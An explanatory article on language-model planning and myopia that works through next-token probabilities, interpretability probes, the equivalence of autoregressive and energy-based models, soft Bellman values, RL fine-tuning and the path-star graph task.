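# Why language models that learn to plan whole sequences can look short-sighted when they generate text

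## What does it mean for a language model to plan, or to be short-sighted?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. A separate rule picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude generate their answers this way. The process doesn't require the network to determine how a sentence will end before starting it, and researchers disagree about whether anything that happens inside the network counts as planning.

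Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, describe a gap between training and use. Training appears to teach models to plan over whole sequences. A theorem by Blondel and colleagues equates learning to predict the next piece of text with learning to model entire texts. Yet the same models often look short-sighted when they generate text, because their internal signals predict little beyond the next few words. Yan and colleagues offer a Bayesian explanation, in which human-written prompts disrupt the model's planning until it has generated enough text of its own. Other researchers blame the training method, the rule that picks each word, or the model's failure to act on reasoning it has already written down. These explanations do not all address the same problem, because different papers use "short-sighted" in different senses.

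### Writing one sentence

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", adapted from a test in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the choice of "an" depends on the word that follows it. A writer who chooses "an" has in some sense already settled on a noun that starts with a vowel sound, before writing that noun.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, conditioning each token on everything before it. The text it conditions on is its context. The context starts as the user's prompt and grows as the model adds its own output. The part the model has generated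 is the self-generated context.

Suppose the context is "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. It then has a further set of probabilities for the noun, which depend on the article. The chain rule of probability multiplies the steps together to give the probability of a whole ending:

| Ending | Article | Noun, given the article | Whole ending |
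|---|---|---|---|
| a bookkeeper | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| a clerk | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| a treasurer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| an accountant | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| an auditor | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

For a sequence of any length the rule is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The 0.4 probability of "an" is also the sum of 0.36 and 0.04, the probabilities of all the endings that begin with "an". So a model whose next-token probabilities are accurate has, in effect, taken the possible endings into account, which is the intuition behind the claim that next-token training teaches foresight. The sum doesn't show how the network arrives at 0.4. The network might represent the noun and work back to the article, or it might have learned a simpler association between talk of financial records and the word "an".

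Models learn these probabilities through teacher forcing. During training, the network receives the true text up to some point and has to predict the true next token. Given "… records is", it should predict "an". Given "… records is an", it should predict "accountant", even if it would have written something other than "an" itself. At generation time there is no true text to follow, so a model that has just produced "a" must continue from "a". In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that these two phases should be kept apart, because a model may fail to execute a plan it has learned, or may never have learned one.

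Decoding is the rule that turns probabilities into an actual token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step. Here it takes "a", then "bookkeeper", which leads to an ending with probability 0.24 even though another ending has probability 0.36. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature adjusts how random the draw is. A temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more likely tokens, temperatures above 1 make the distribution more even, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

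Sharpening each word choice separately can favor a different word than sharpening whole sequences. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, "a" rises from 0.60 to 0.69. But if we square and rescale the probabilities of the five whole endings instead, the endings that begin with "an" come out ahead, with a combined probability of 0.52. This new distribution over whole sequences is called the power distribution. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the ordinary step-by-step version "myopic temperature scaling". Nearly everyone uses it because exact scaling over whole sequences is, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, intractable for a language model. Rescaling requires a sum over every possible sequence, which is easy for five endings but impossible in practice for a paragraph written with a vocabulary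 of tens of thousands.

### Looking inside the network

Before it produces probabilities, the network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, each of which adds something to it. The list at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so what the network computes at "records" is still available when it chooses the article. The last layer's hidden state at the last position is used to compute the scores for the next token.

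To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the hidden state alone. For the accountant sentence, they would collect the hidden states at "is" from many similar sentences and train the probe to predict the noun two tokens later. If the probe predicts the noun accurately in sentences it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about the noun.

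Researchers have become careful about how much this proves. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself. They recommend a control in which the probe has to learn random labels. If it learns those nearly as well, its success on the real task means little. They also warn that later layers may never use the information the probe finds. Probes for future text have a more basic problem, which is that they can succeed even when the model does no planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose tokens a probe could predict far in advance.

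Causal interventions get closer to the question. Here the researcher changes a hidden state while the network is running and watches the output. One method removes information: if a probe has found that a direction *w* in the hidden state *h* encodes the noun, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*,

$$\tilde{h}=h-\frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w\rVert^{2}}\,w,$$

and lets the network carry on. Another, activation patching, copies part of a hidden state from one run into another. One might take the state at "is" from a sentence about someone who treats patients, insert it into the sentence about financial records, and see whether the article switches from "an" to "a" and the noun to "doctor".

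Hanna and Ameisen base their definition of latent planning on this kind of evidence. The model must internally represent a later word or concept, and that representation must cause the model both to produce that word or concept (forward planning) and to write a lead-up that fits it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may well form at "Texas" and cause the model to produce the last word, but "is" would have come next anyway, so backward planning is missing. In the accountant sentence, backward planning can show up in the choice of article. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws a similar line between "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, and "causally active planning sites", which only patching can establish.

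Language models can also plan in the text they generate. Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. Each sentence enters the context, so a model can consider an option, write down what would follow, and condition its later tokens on what it wrote. It can do this without a hidden state that represents text far ahead.

### Three things called short-sighted

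In research on hidden states, a model is short-sighted when its hidden states lack information about later output. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "myopic planning horizon" for hidden states that support the next local step of reasoning but not the whole route. The researchers train probes to predict upcoming tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer from a single hidden state. In one task, the model must determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The model counts in writing, and the probe shows how long before the end of the count the answer can be predicted from the hidden state.

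*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses "myopic" in a stricter sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. It calls a model myopic if the computation at each position serves only the prediction at that position. Such a model can still compute features that happen to help with later predictions, which the paper calls breadcrumbs. At "is", for example, anything that helps to predict "an" will probably also help to predict "accountant" one step later. Pre-caching is computation done specifically for a later prediction, such as working out "accountant" at "financial", where it doesn't help to predict "records". Finding the noun with a probe is not enough to distinguish breadcrumbs from pre-caching.

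Decoding is short-sighted when it picks tokens without regard to what can follow them. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, measure this with a "myopic gap", the probability of the most likely complete sequence minus the probability of the sequence that greedy decoding produces. In the invented example, the gap is 0.36 − 0.24 = 0.12. The greedy rule causes this gap, since the network's probabilities were enough to find the more likely sequence.

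The last sense concerns actions and their consequences in a game or a task. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have models play four-in-a-row, a board game in which players take turns placing pieces and try to line up four. Their myopic rule scores each candidate move by the board position immediately after it. The opposite rule follows each line of play to its end, assumes that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply, and passes the resulting value back to the first move. A move that makes three in a row can score highly under the myopic rule and still lose to the opponent's next piece, a reply the model may already have written down in its chain of thought.

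A model can have one of these faults without the others. A network might represent "accountant" clearly at the word "is" and still emit "a" under greedy decoding. A model whose hidden states represent nothing beyond the next step could still play a far-sighted game by writing out lines of play and choosing its moves based on what it wrote. Better decoding would not guarantee better actions either, because probability in a language model measures how typical a text is, not whether it is correct, as Aboulalaâ stresses. If a model were trained on the games of impatient players, a decoding rule that found its most likely complete game would find a typical impatient game, which would have no myopic gap but many short-sighted moves.

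### Absent, weak or unused

Suppose a model writes "a accountant" or walks into an obvious loss. The model may never have computed the information that would have prevented the mistake. It may have computed that information, but the effect on the output was too weak to outweigh other influences. Or the information may be present and have no effect on the choice at all. The mistake looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If the information is absent, more or different training would be the natural response, and a better decoding rule could not help. Which of these explanations accounts for the short-sightedness that Yan and colleagues describe, and does the answer change from hidden states to token choice to action?

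The obvious first test for a plan is to train a probe on the model's activations. If the probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the plan is absent, because the information may be in another layer or in a form too complicated for that probe. The evidence is stronger if the same kind of probe succeeds at a later position, such as after the model has finished counting, but fails at every earlier one.

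If the probe succeeds, interventions can help show whether the signal it finds is weak or unused. Suppose the model gives "an" a probability of 0.3 when it should be close to 1. If removing the accountant signal lowers the probability to 0.1 and amplifying the signal raises it above 0.5, the signal appears to be used but weak. If neither change affects the probability, the signal appears unused. Either conclusion can be wrong. Amplifying almost anything in a network enough will disturb its output, so Hanna and Ameisen, who set planning features to five times their usual strength, run the same test on randomly chosen features for comparison. Barez and colleagues note that when removal has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same output by another path.

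The natural way to test token choice is to keep the network fixed and change the decoding rule. If greedy decoding produces "a bookkeeper" but a rule that examines continuations produces "an accountant", the network's probabilities were enough to find "an accountant". But such a rule usually runs the network forward several times to see where each option leads, so the foresight may come from those extra runs and need not have been in any hidden state when the article was chosen.

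Actions allow more direct tests, because some of the relevant information is in plain text. Chen and colleagues delete selected paragraphs from a chain of thought and check whether the move changes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) addresses cases where the information is internal, using an agent that moves through a small grid of cells. The researchers use probes to estimate what the agent believes about the state of the grid, and separately use its past choices to estimate how much it values each state. They can then examine whether an action was poor given the agent's own beliefs and values, or only because its beliefs about the grid were wrong.

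## Why should training on the next token teach a model to look ahead?

The invented probabilities for the accountant sentence gave "an" a probability of 0.4 because the endings that begin with "an" add up to 0.4. A trained network's probabilities aren't guaranteed to be consistent in this way, because training penalized it only for mispredicting the next token, and the penalty contains no term for how the sentence ends. Nevertheless, Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that the model with the lowest possible penalty has token scores that take every possible continuation into account. Their proof, which appeared in December 2025 and then at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, works by translating one kind of model into another.

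### Scoring a whole response

An energy-based model gives a single score to a complete response. If *x* is the prompt and *y* the response, the score *R*(*x*, *y*) is higher the better they fit together. The name comes from physics, where states of low energy are the more probable ones, and *R* plays the part of a negative energy. To turn scores into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by the total:

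$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp R(x,y')}.$$

Such a model takes the ending into account automatically, because it scores only finished texts. But it requires too much computation to be practical, for the same reason as exact temperature scaling over whole sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the sum in the denominator has about 10<sup>47</sup> terms for ten-token responses alone.

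An autoregressive model gives each candidate token *y* in a context *s* a local score *q*(*s*, *y*), usually called a logit. To get probabilities, it exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum over the vocabulary only. Generation therefore takes little compute, but a score for one token has no obvious connection to the quality of the finished text.

To compare the two, Blondel and colleagues write the score of a whole response as a sum of immediate scores *r*(*s*, *y*), one for each token. Any score can be written this way, since one can put the entire score on the last token and zero on the others. They then ask which local scores *q* would make the autoregressive model assign every response the same probability as the energy-based model does. Setting *q* equal to *r* doesn't work, as a small example shows.

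Suppose each response has two tokens. The first is either A, with an immediate score of 0, or B, with an immediate score of 1. The second is either C or D. After A, C scores 3 and D scores 0. After B, both C and D score 0.

| Response | First score | Second score | Total | Exponential of total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.757 |
| A, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.038 |
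| B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 |
| B, D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 |

A model that chose the first token by immediate scores alone would give A a probability of 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 27%. But the responses that begin with A have a combined probability of about 80%, because A makes possible a high-scoring continuation that the immediate scores don't reflect.

The correction is to add up the exponentiated scores of the continuations from each first token and take the natural logarithm. This gives log(20.09 + 1) = 3.05 for A and log(1 + 1) = 0.69 for B. These numbers are the soft values of the two contexts, which measure how good the future from each one is. Adding them to the immediate scores gives 0 + 3.05 = 3.05 for A and 1 + 0.69 = 1.69 for B. Exponentiating these totals and dividing each by their sum now gives A a probability of about 80%, as in the table. After A, the model gives C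 a probability of 20.09/21.09 = 0.953, and 0.795 × 0.953 recovers the 0.757 for the whole response.

For responses of any length, the mapping is

$$q(s,y)=r(s,y)+V(s\oplus y),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{j}\exp q(s,j),$$

where *s* ⊕ *y* is the context with *y* added at the end. A token that ends the response has no future, so its score is just *r*.

The formula follows from the chain rule of probability. In the two-token case, the probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin with it. With *Z* for the total over all responses,

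$$P(y_1)=\sum_{y_2}\frac{e^{\,r(y_1)+r(y_1,y_2)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{\,r(y_1)}\sum_{y_2}e^{\,r(y_1,y_2)}}{Z}=\frac{e^{\,r(y_1)+V(y_1)}}{Z}.$$

Summing over the second token gives the soft value. For a longer response, we sum over the last token, include the result in the score of the token before it, and repeat until we reach the first token. The first token's score then contains a contribution from every possible ending.

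The mapping also runs in reverse, because *r* is *q* minus the soft value of the next context. So each set of immediate scores corresponds to exactly one set of local scores, and the two assign identical probabilities to every response. Computing *r* from *q* takes work proportional to the length of the response, but computing *q* from *r* means visiting every possible continuation, and their number grows exponentially with length.

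### The soft Bellman equation

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that bring reward over time, had known this formula for years. In their terms, the context is a state, the next token is an action, and the context plus that token is the next state. A Bellman equation defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to.

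In the classical version, the value of a state is the value of the best action available there. After A, this is 3, the score of C. The soft version replaces the maximum with the logarithm of the summed exponentials, so weaker continuations count a little too, and the value becomes 3.05. Having several continuations also raises the soft value, which is why B has a soft value of 0.69 even though both of its continuations score 0. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a different convention and weights the continuations by a reference model's probabilities. With equal weights on C and D, the soft value after A drops to 2.36, between the average continuation (1.5) and the best one (3).

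Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which shrinks rewards the further off they are and so makes an agent somewhat short-sighted. When an agent can return to an earlier state or continue forever, the discount also guarantees that the equation has a unique solution. Text of limited length doesn't need a discount. Each token makes the context longer, so a context never recurs within a response, and one can solve the equation exactly by working back from the end. The mapping of Blondel and colleagues therefore has no discount. A score on the thousandth token counts in full toward the choice of the first, so a discount in this formula can't be what makes real models short-sighted.

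*From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) proved that the token-level targets of one method for training sequence models satisfy the soft Bellman equation. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) proved the one-to-one correspondence for language models. It also showed that any language model has the optimal soft scores for some reward function, though that function may be erratic. This is true even of a network with random weights that has never been trained on text, so the correspondence looks much less impressive as evidence of foresight.

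The split between immediate score and future value is also partly arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all the scores in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the soft value of that context and hence the immediate score of the token before it. Suppose we replace each score in the example model with the logarithm of the corresponding probability, so that A has −0.23 and B has −1.58. The exponentials of the scores now add up to one in every context, so the soft value, which represented lookahead, is always zero. The immediate scores alone give A its 80%, and the model generates exactly the same text as before.

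Finding a soft value in a trained model's logits therefore doesn't show that the model looks ahead, because the term has a definite meaning only when something outside the model, such as a human grader or the rules of a game, fixes the immediate scores. Without that, the result is still substantial, but it is only about probabilities. It shows that a correct probability for the next token must agree with the correct probabilities of all the endings.

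### What next-token training minimizes

Nobody computes soft values during ordinary training, because that would take an exponential amount of computation and developers don't have a score for every piece of text. The model instead learns about endings from the training data.

If we sample 10,000 training texts from the table above, about 7,950 will begin with A, because the response A, C is so common. A model that learns how often each first token occurs will give A a probability near 0.795, the figure that includes the soft value, without seeing any scores. This works because endings that score well are frequent in the data, and so are the tokens that lead to them. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same idea as a change of parameters, in which an autoregressive network directly learns the result of the sum over future tokens that the whole-sequence approach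 has to compute.

The formal argument needs only a property of logarithms. Under teacher forcing, the loss on a text is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so

$$-\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=-\log p(y\mid x).$$

The left side is the next-token loss, and the right side is the loss for the whole response. Blondel and colleagues use this and the mapping to prove that the two kinds of model have the same minimum loss, so no energy-based model, however it scores complete responses, can fit the data better than the best autoregressive model. The mapping turns the best immediate scores into the best local ones. At the minimum, both models match the distribution of the data exactly, so the researchers conclude that teacher forcing is optimal "in function space".

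That qualification means the score function can take any value in any context, independently of its other values, as though the model were a table with a separate entry for every combination of context and token. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, and changing one parameter changes its scores in many contexts at once.

A common complaint about teacher forcing is that a model trained only on true text is never trained to continue its own. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) write in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* that such models never learn to handle the errors that compound during generation. The result implies that this complaint holds only for models that fall short of the minimum loss, as every large language model does. A model at the exact minimum would make no errors to compound, because it would produce contexts with the same frequencies as the training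 data, and its training would already have covered them.

### How much do errors matter?

Blondel and colleagues also bound the damage when the local scores are slightly wrong. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to a response sampled from the first. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If *q*\* stands for the exact scores, *q* for the model's scores and *T* for the maximum length, then

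$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{whole}},p_{\text{next}}\big)\le 2T\max_{s,y}\lvert q^{*}(s,y)-q(s,y)\rvert .$$

An error in the scores of one context can change the log probabilities there by at most twice its size, and the errors add up over the length of the response. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound on the divergence is 10. A divergence of 10 would mean that the model typically underestimates the probability of the target's responses by a factor of about 22,000. The true divergence may be far smaller, because the bound assumes the largest error at every step. Still, the guarantee becomes loose for long responses, where planning would be most useful.

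Blondel and colleagues use an earlier approximation theorem to show that some causal transformer can make the largest error as small as one likes. The transformer is the standard architecture for language models, and "causal" means that each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The theorem requires the network's width to grow with the vocabulary. It shows that suitable weights exist but leaves open whether training would find them.

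The researchers then tested the theory on two synthetic languages small enough to enumerate. One had 8 tokens and sequences of length 4, for 4,096 possible sequences, and the other had 4 tokens and sequences of length 8, for 65,536. They trained a causal transformer on the next-token loss and an energy-based model, a transformer without the causal restriction, on the whole-sequence loss. The networks had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. Both kinds of model converged to the same minimum and, more surprisingly, their losses stayed close throughout training. When the researchers used the mapping to convert the trained energy-based model's scores, the results matched the logits the autoregressive model had learned, although this agreement was harder to reach with a different distribution of data.

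The near-identical loss curves are the most interesting finding here, because the theorem covers only the end point of training. They suggest that the causal restriction did not make these problems noticeably harder. But the conditions were very favorable. The researchers calculated the loss exactly over all possible sequences, so neither model had to generalize from a sample, and no sequence was longer than eight tokens. Summarizing a future of seven tokens from a vocabulary of four is very different from summarizing the rest of an essay.

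### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers don't stop at predicting text. After this first stage, known as pretraining, they commonly use reinforcement learning to make the model's responses more helpful or more often correct. A reward *R* scores each complete response, perhaps by predicting what human graders would prefer or by checking the answer to a math problem. Training then looks for a distribution *p* that maximizes

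$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\,[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model *p*<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model as it was before this stage, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The objective has a known exact solution:

$$p^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

This is an energy-based model. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each complete response by a factor that depends on the reward, then renormalizes.

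To apply this to the accountant sentence, suppose graders give a reward of 2 to the ending "an auditor" and 0 to the other four, with *β* set to 1. The reward multiplies the weight of "an auditor" by 7.39, from 0.04 to 0.30, which becomes a probability of 0.24 after renormalization. The probability of "an" also rises, from 0.40 to 0.52, even though no grader rewarded the article itself. The lookahead term has a definite meaning here because the graders set the reward independently of the model. To reach the optimum, the model has to raise the probability of "an" when it chooses the article, because of a noun it hasn't written yet.

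Even though we know the optimum, we can't sample from it directly, because that requires the same impossible sum over all responses. Reinforcement learning instead searches for an autoregressive model that comes close to it. Blondel and colleagues describe this as distillation, which means training a model that is easy to sample from to imitate one that is hard to sample from.

Methods differ in how they pass the reward back to early tokens. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, the reward arrives only with the final token, and earlier tokens carry only the penalty for leaving the reference model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Its inventors derived it by treating a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues derive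 it token by token and find that the logits act as *q*, so comparing two finished responses also trains the scores of the tokens within them. *ShiQ* (2025) turns the Bellman equation into a loss that is zero when each token's score equals its reward plus the soft value of what follows. One version of its guarantee requires training data that cover every response the reference model could give, which no real dataset does.

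Reinforcement learning also trains the model on text it has generated, which teacher forcing does not. But it gives the model little feedback, since a thousand-token response may receive only a single number as its reward. Jelassi and colleagues add that training with automatically checked answers makes the model's probabilities less reliable. Their method compares generated continuations with real ones through statistics of the network's internal features. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of training with checked answers without using a reward, and it improved the model's predictions of real text. This is some evidence that sequence-level training can teach a model something that next-token training leaves out in practice, even though the two objectives have the same minimum in theory.

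### From the theorem to real models

All of this describes a model at the minimum of its loss. Next-token training fails to teach a simple plan on Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, but Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound and the difficulty is reaching its minimum. That reply is consistent with their theorem, but any observed failure of planning could be blamed on imperfect training in the same way, so no such failure could refute the theorem. How well the theorem describes actual models depends on how close they come to the minimum in contexts where looking ahead matters. A low average loss doesn't show that they come close in those contexts, because most tokens in ordinary text can be predicted without considering how the text will end.

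An autoregressive model may struggle in those contexts because it must estimate the soft value from the past alone, while a model of whole responses can read the finished text before scoring it. For example, suppose a response fills in a sudoku grid, and a correct grid earns a high score while any other grid earns a very low one. Scoring a finished grid takes a quick check of the rows, columns and boxes. Finding the soft value after the first digit requires knowing whether that digit can belong to a correct grid, which may require solving most of the puzzle before writing the rest. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this "dual task" of scoring the present token and summarizing the future, but leave open how much harder it is than scoring complete responses and whether written reasoning would make it easier.

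Even a perfect model needn't contain anything we would recognize as a plan, because the theorem, like the sum behind the 0.4 for "an", concerns only the network's output probabilities. A lookup table that stored 0.795 for A would satisfy it. The lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* accurately describes a perfect next-word predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The theorem equates the two models' full probability distributions, so it applies to plain sampling and not to greedy or low-temperature decoding.

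A model trained on next tokens can learn foresight from the people who wrote its training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that the logits of any such model are the optimal scores for a reward hidden in that data. The proof assumes that the writers were near-optimal experts, which is reasonable for some text. A detective novelist usually knows who did it by the time they write the first chapter, and a predictor that matched the novel's probabilities perfectly would have to reflect the clues planted there.

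But suppose the writers in the two-token example chose their first token by its immediate score, without considering the second. They would write A only 27% of the time. A perfect next-token predictor trained on their text would also give A 27%, because that would minimize its loss. The mapping would still hold, but with different scores. Someone who inferred whole-response scores from this text would rank A, C (probability 0.26) below both responses that begin with B (0.37 each), and would mistake the writers' failure to look ahead for a preference for B.

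## When does training fail to teach lookahead?

The equivalence theorem describes a model that has reached the minimum of its loss. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan published a small puzzle on which next-token training fails to reach that minimum. A few lines of code can solve the puzzle, but language models trained on 200,000 examples did no better than guessing. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the training objective, the training data or the puzzle itself causes the failure.

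### The path-star task

A path-star graph has several arms of equal length leading out from a central start node. Each node is labeled with a random number. The model receives all the connections in shuffled order, along with the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must write the path from the start to the goal.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a small example. Three arms run from the start node, 4. One goes through 8 and 2 to 7, another through 9 and 1 to 3, and the third through 5 and 10 to 6. The model receives the nine connections as a shuffled list, which might begin with 9–1, 10–6 and 8–2. If the goal is 7, the correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

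Only the step from 4 to 8 requires planning. Node 4 connects to 8, 9 and 5, and the model can't tell from these three nodes alone which one leads to 7. Working backward from the goal is easy, because only one connection leads into 7 (from 2) and only one leads into 2 (from 8). But the model has to write the path from the start, so it must trace the path back from 7 internally before it writes 8.

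Under teacher forcing, the example gives the network three predictions to learn:

| Path so far | Next node | What the network needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Find the arm that ends at 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Look up the connection that leaves 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Look up the connection that leaves 2 |

The lookups in the last two rows work without the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. A network learns the shortcut quickly because it is simple. After that, the loss on the later nodes is close to zero, and only the first step still provides a training signal for learning about whole arms.

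That pressure gives training very little guidance. To predict 8, the network must chain several operations, and one wrong operation usually makes the answer wrong, so getting most of the chain right doesn't lower the loss. With ten candidates for each operation, there are 1,000 possible chains of three operations and a million chains of six. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that learning from the first step alone takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. They also note exceptions. Every operation in this puzzle is the same backward lookup, so a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten chains to try.

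They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 large) and Mamba, a network with a different architecture. The test graphs always had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs. For GPT-2 large, the percentages of correct paths were as follows, with arm lengths that leave out the start node:

| Graph | Guessing | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
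|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, the models picked an arm at random and followed it. When given a random neighbor of the start as the first step, they continued along that arm to its end more than 95% of the time on all but the 20-arm graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. The error comes at the first step, which makes it different from the familiar complaint that small errors compound (a 1% error rate per token gives an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens). Given the correct first node, the small transformer wrote the rest of the path almost perfectly, even on paths of 40 nodes.

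In the reversed version, the model writes the path from the goal to the start, so each step has only one possible continuation. The model's near-perfect results show that it can learn the backward lookup when the training text includes each step of it.

Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the true path in the input with identical dummy tokens. The network still has to predict every node, but it can't use the previous node to look up the next. GPT-2 large learned the nodes near the goal first and then the earlier ones, as expected if it was working backward. To produce the first node correctly, it had to work out the arm internally, so this is real lookahead. But the method is unreliable. The small transformer learned only the easiest graph, Mamba learned none, and GPT-2 large couldn't fit the training data on the widest and longest graphs.

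### Is the objective at fault?

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame next-token prediction during training. The first step is hard to learn in isolation, even without the shortcut. GPT-2 large stayed at chance when they trained it to predict only the first node, and Frydenlund got the same result with a smaller model. The shortcut matters because it uses up supervision that could have helped, not because it actively gets in the way.

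Blondel and colleagues attribute the failure to optimization rather than the objective, and the arithmetic supports them. In Frydenlund's example, a model that picks one of the three arms at random has an expected loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, on the first node and almost nothing on the others. A model that plans has zero loss on every node, so the objective penalizes the failure to plan. Frydenlund also proved that weights that solve the task exist, by writing a program for it in a language whose programs translate into transformers, including causal ones.

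In the original experiments, the models reached 100% accuracy on their training graphs, including the first steps, by memorizing them. Their training loss was therefore close to its minimum, but they failed to generalize, so "optimization failure" doesn't quite describe what happened. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) provides a clearer example of optimization failure. It used newly generated graphs throughout training so that memorizing a fixed set would not work, and the causal transformer still stayed at chance, even on graphs with only nine nodes.

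Frydenlund's earlier experiments showed that a model can succeed under teacher forcing. A model that read the graph without the causal restriction, but wrote the path one token at a time under teacher forcing, learned the three-arm task in up to 5 of 11 runs, but only when its training data paired each graph with several goals. A transformer with no causal restriction at all, trained to fill in hidden nodes, succeeded in nearly every run. The restriction makes the task harder because information can flow only forward through the shuffled list of connections, so the network needs different rules depending on which of two connections comes first.

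In the 2025 experiments, ordinary causal transformers learned the task with teacher forcing once Frydenlund changed the training data. One change was to make the target a random node on the correct arm instead of always the last one. In the example, a target of 8 needs no backward lookup, a target of 2 needs one and a target of 7 needs two, so the network can learn the lookups one at a time. Another change was to hide some of the true nodes in the path from the input. If 8 is hidden, the network can still predict 2 by going back one step from 7, a step it also needs to predict 8. Mixing arms of different lengths also helped.

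The shortcut remains available in some of these versions, so removing it isn't essential. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they divide the task into smaller ones that the network can learn separately. Revealing the previous node in the original task spoils this division by making most of the predictions trivial, which Frydenlund calls "supervision adulteration". On this account, the fault lies in how the data present the problem, since most of these experiments keep the same next-token objective.

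All of the remedies became less reliable as the graphs grew, which makes the evidence less convincing. The random-target method also succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs under the original conditions, with a fixed training set, 100 possible node names and the question placed after the graph.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task is about planning. In one experiment, models first had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs, which involves following each arm but not choosing between them. They learned to do this in only 4 of 80 runs, usually because they could name a first node but couldn't find the end of its arm. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies in following an arm, but a less persuasive reason to stop calling the task planning, since lookahead here requires following an arm internally before committing to a first step.

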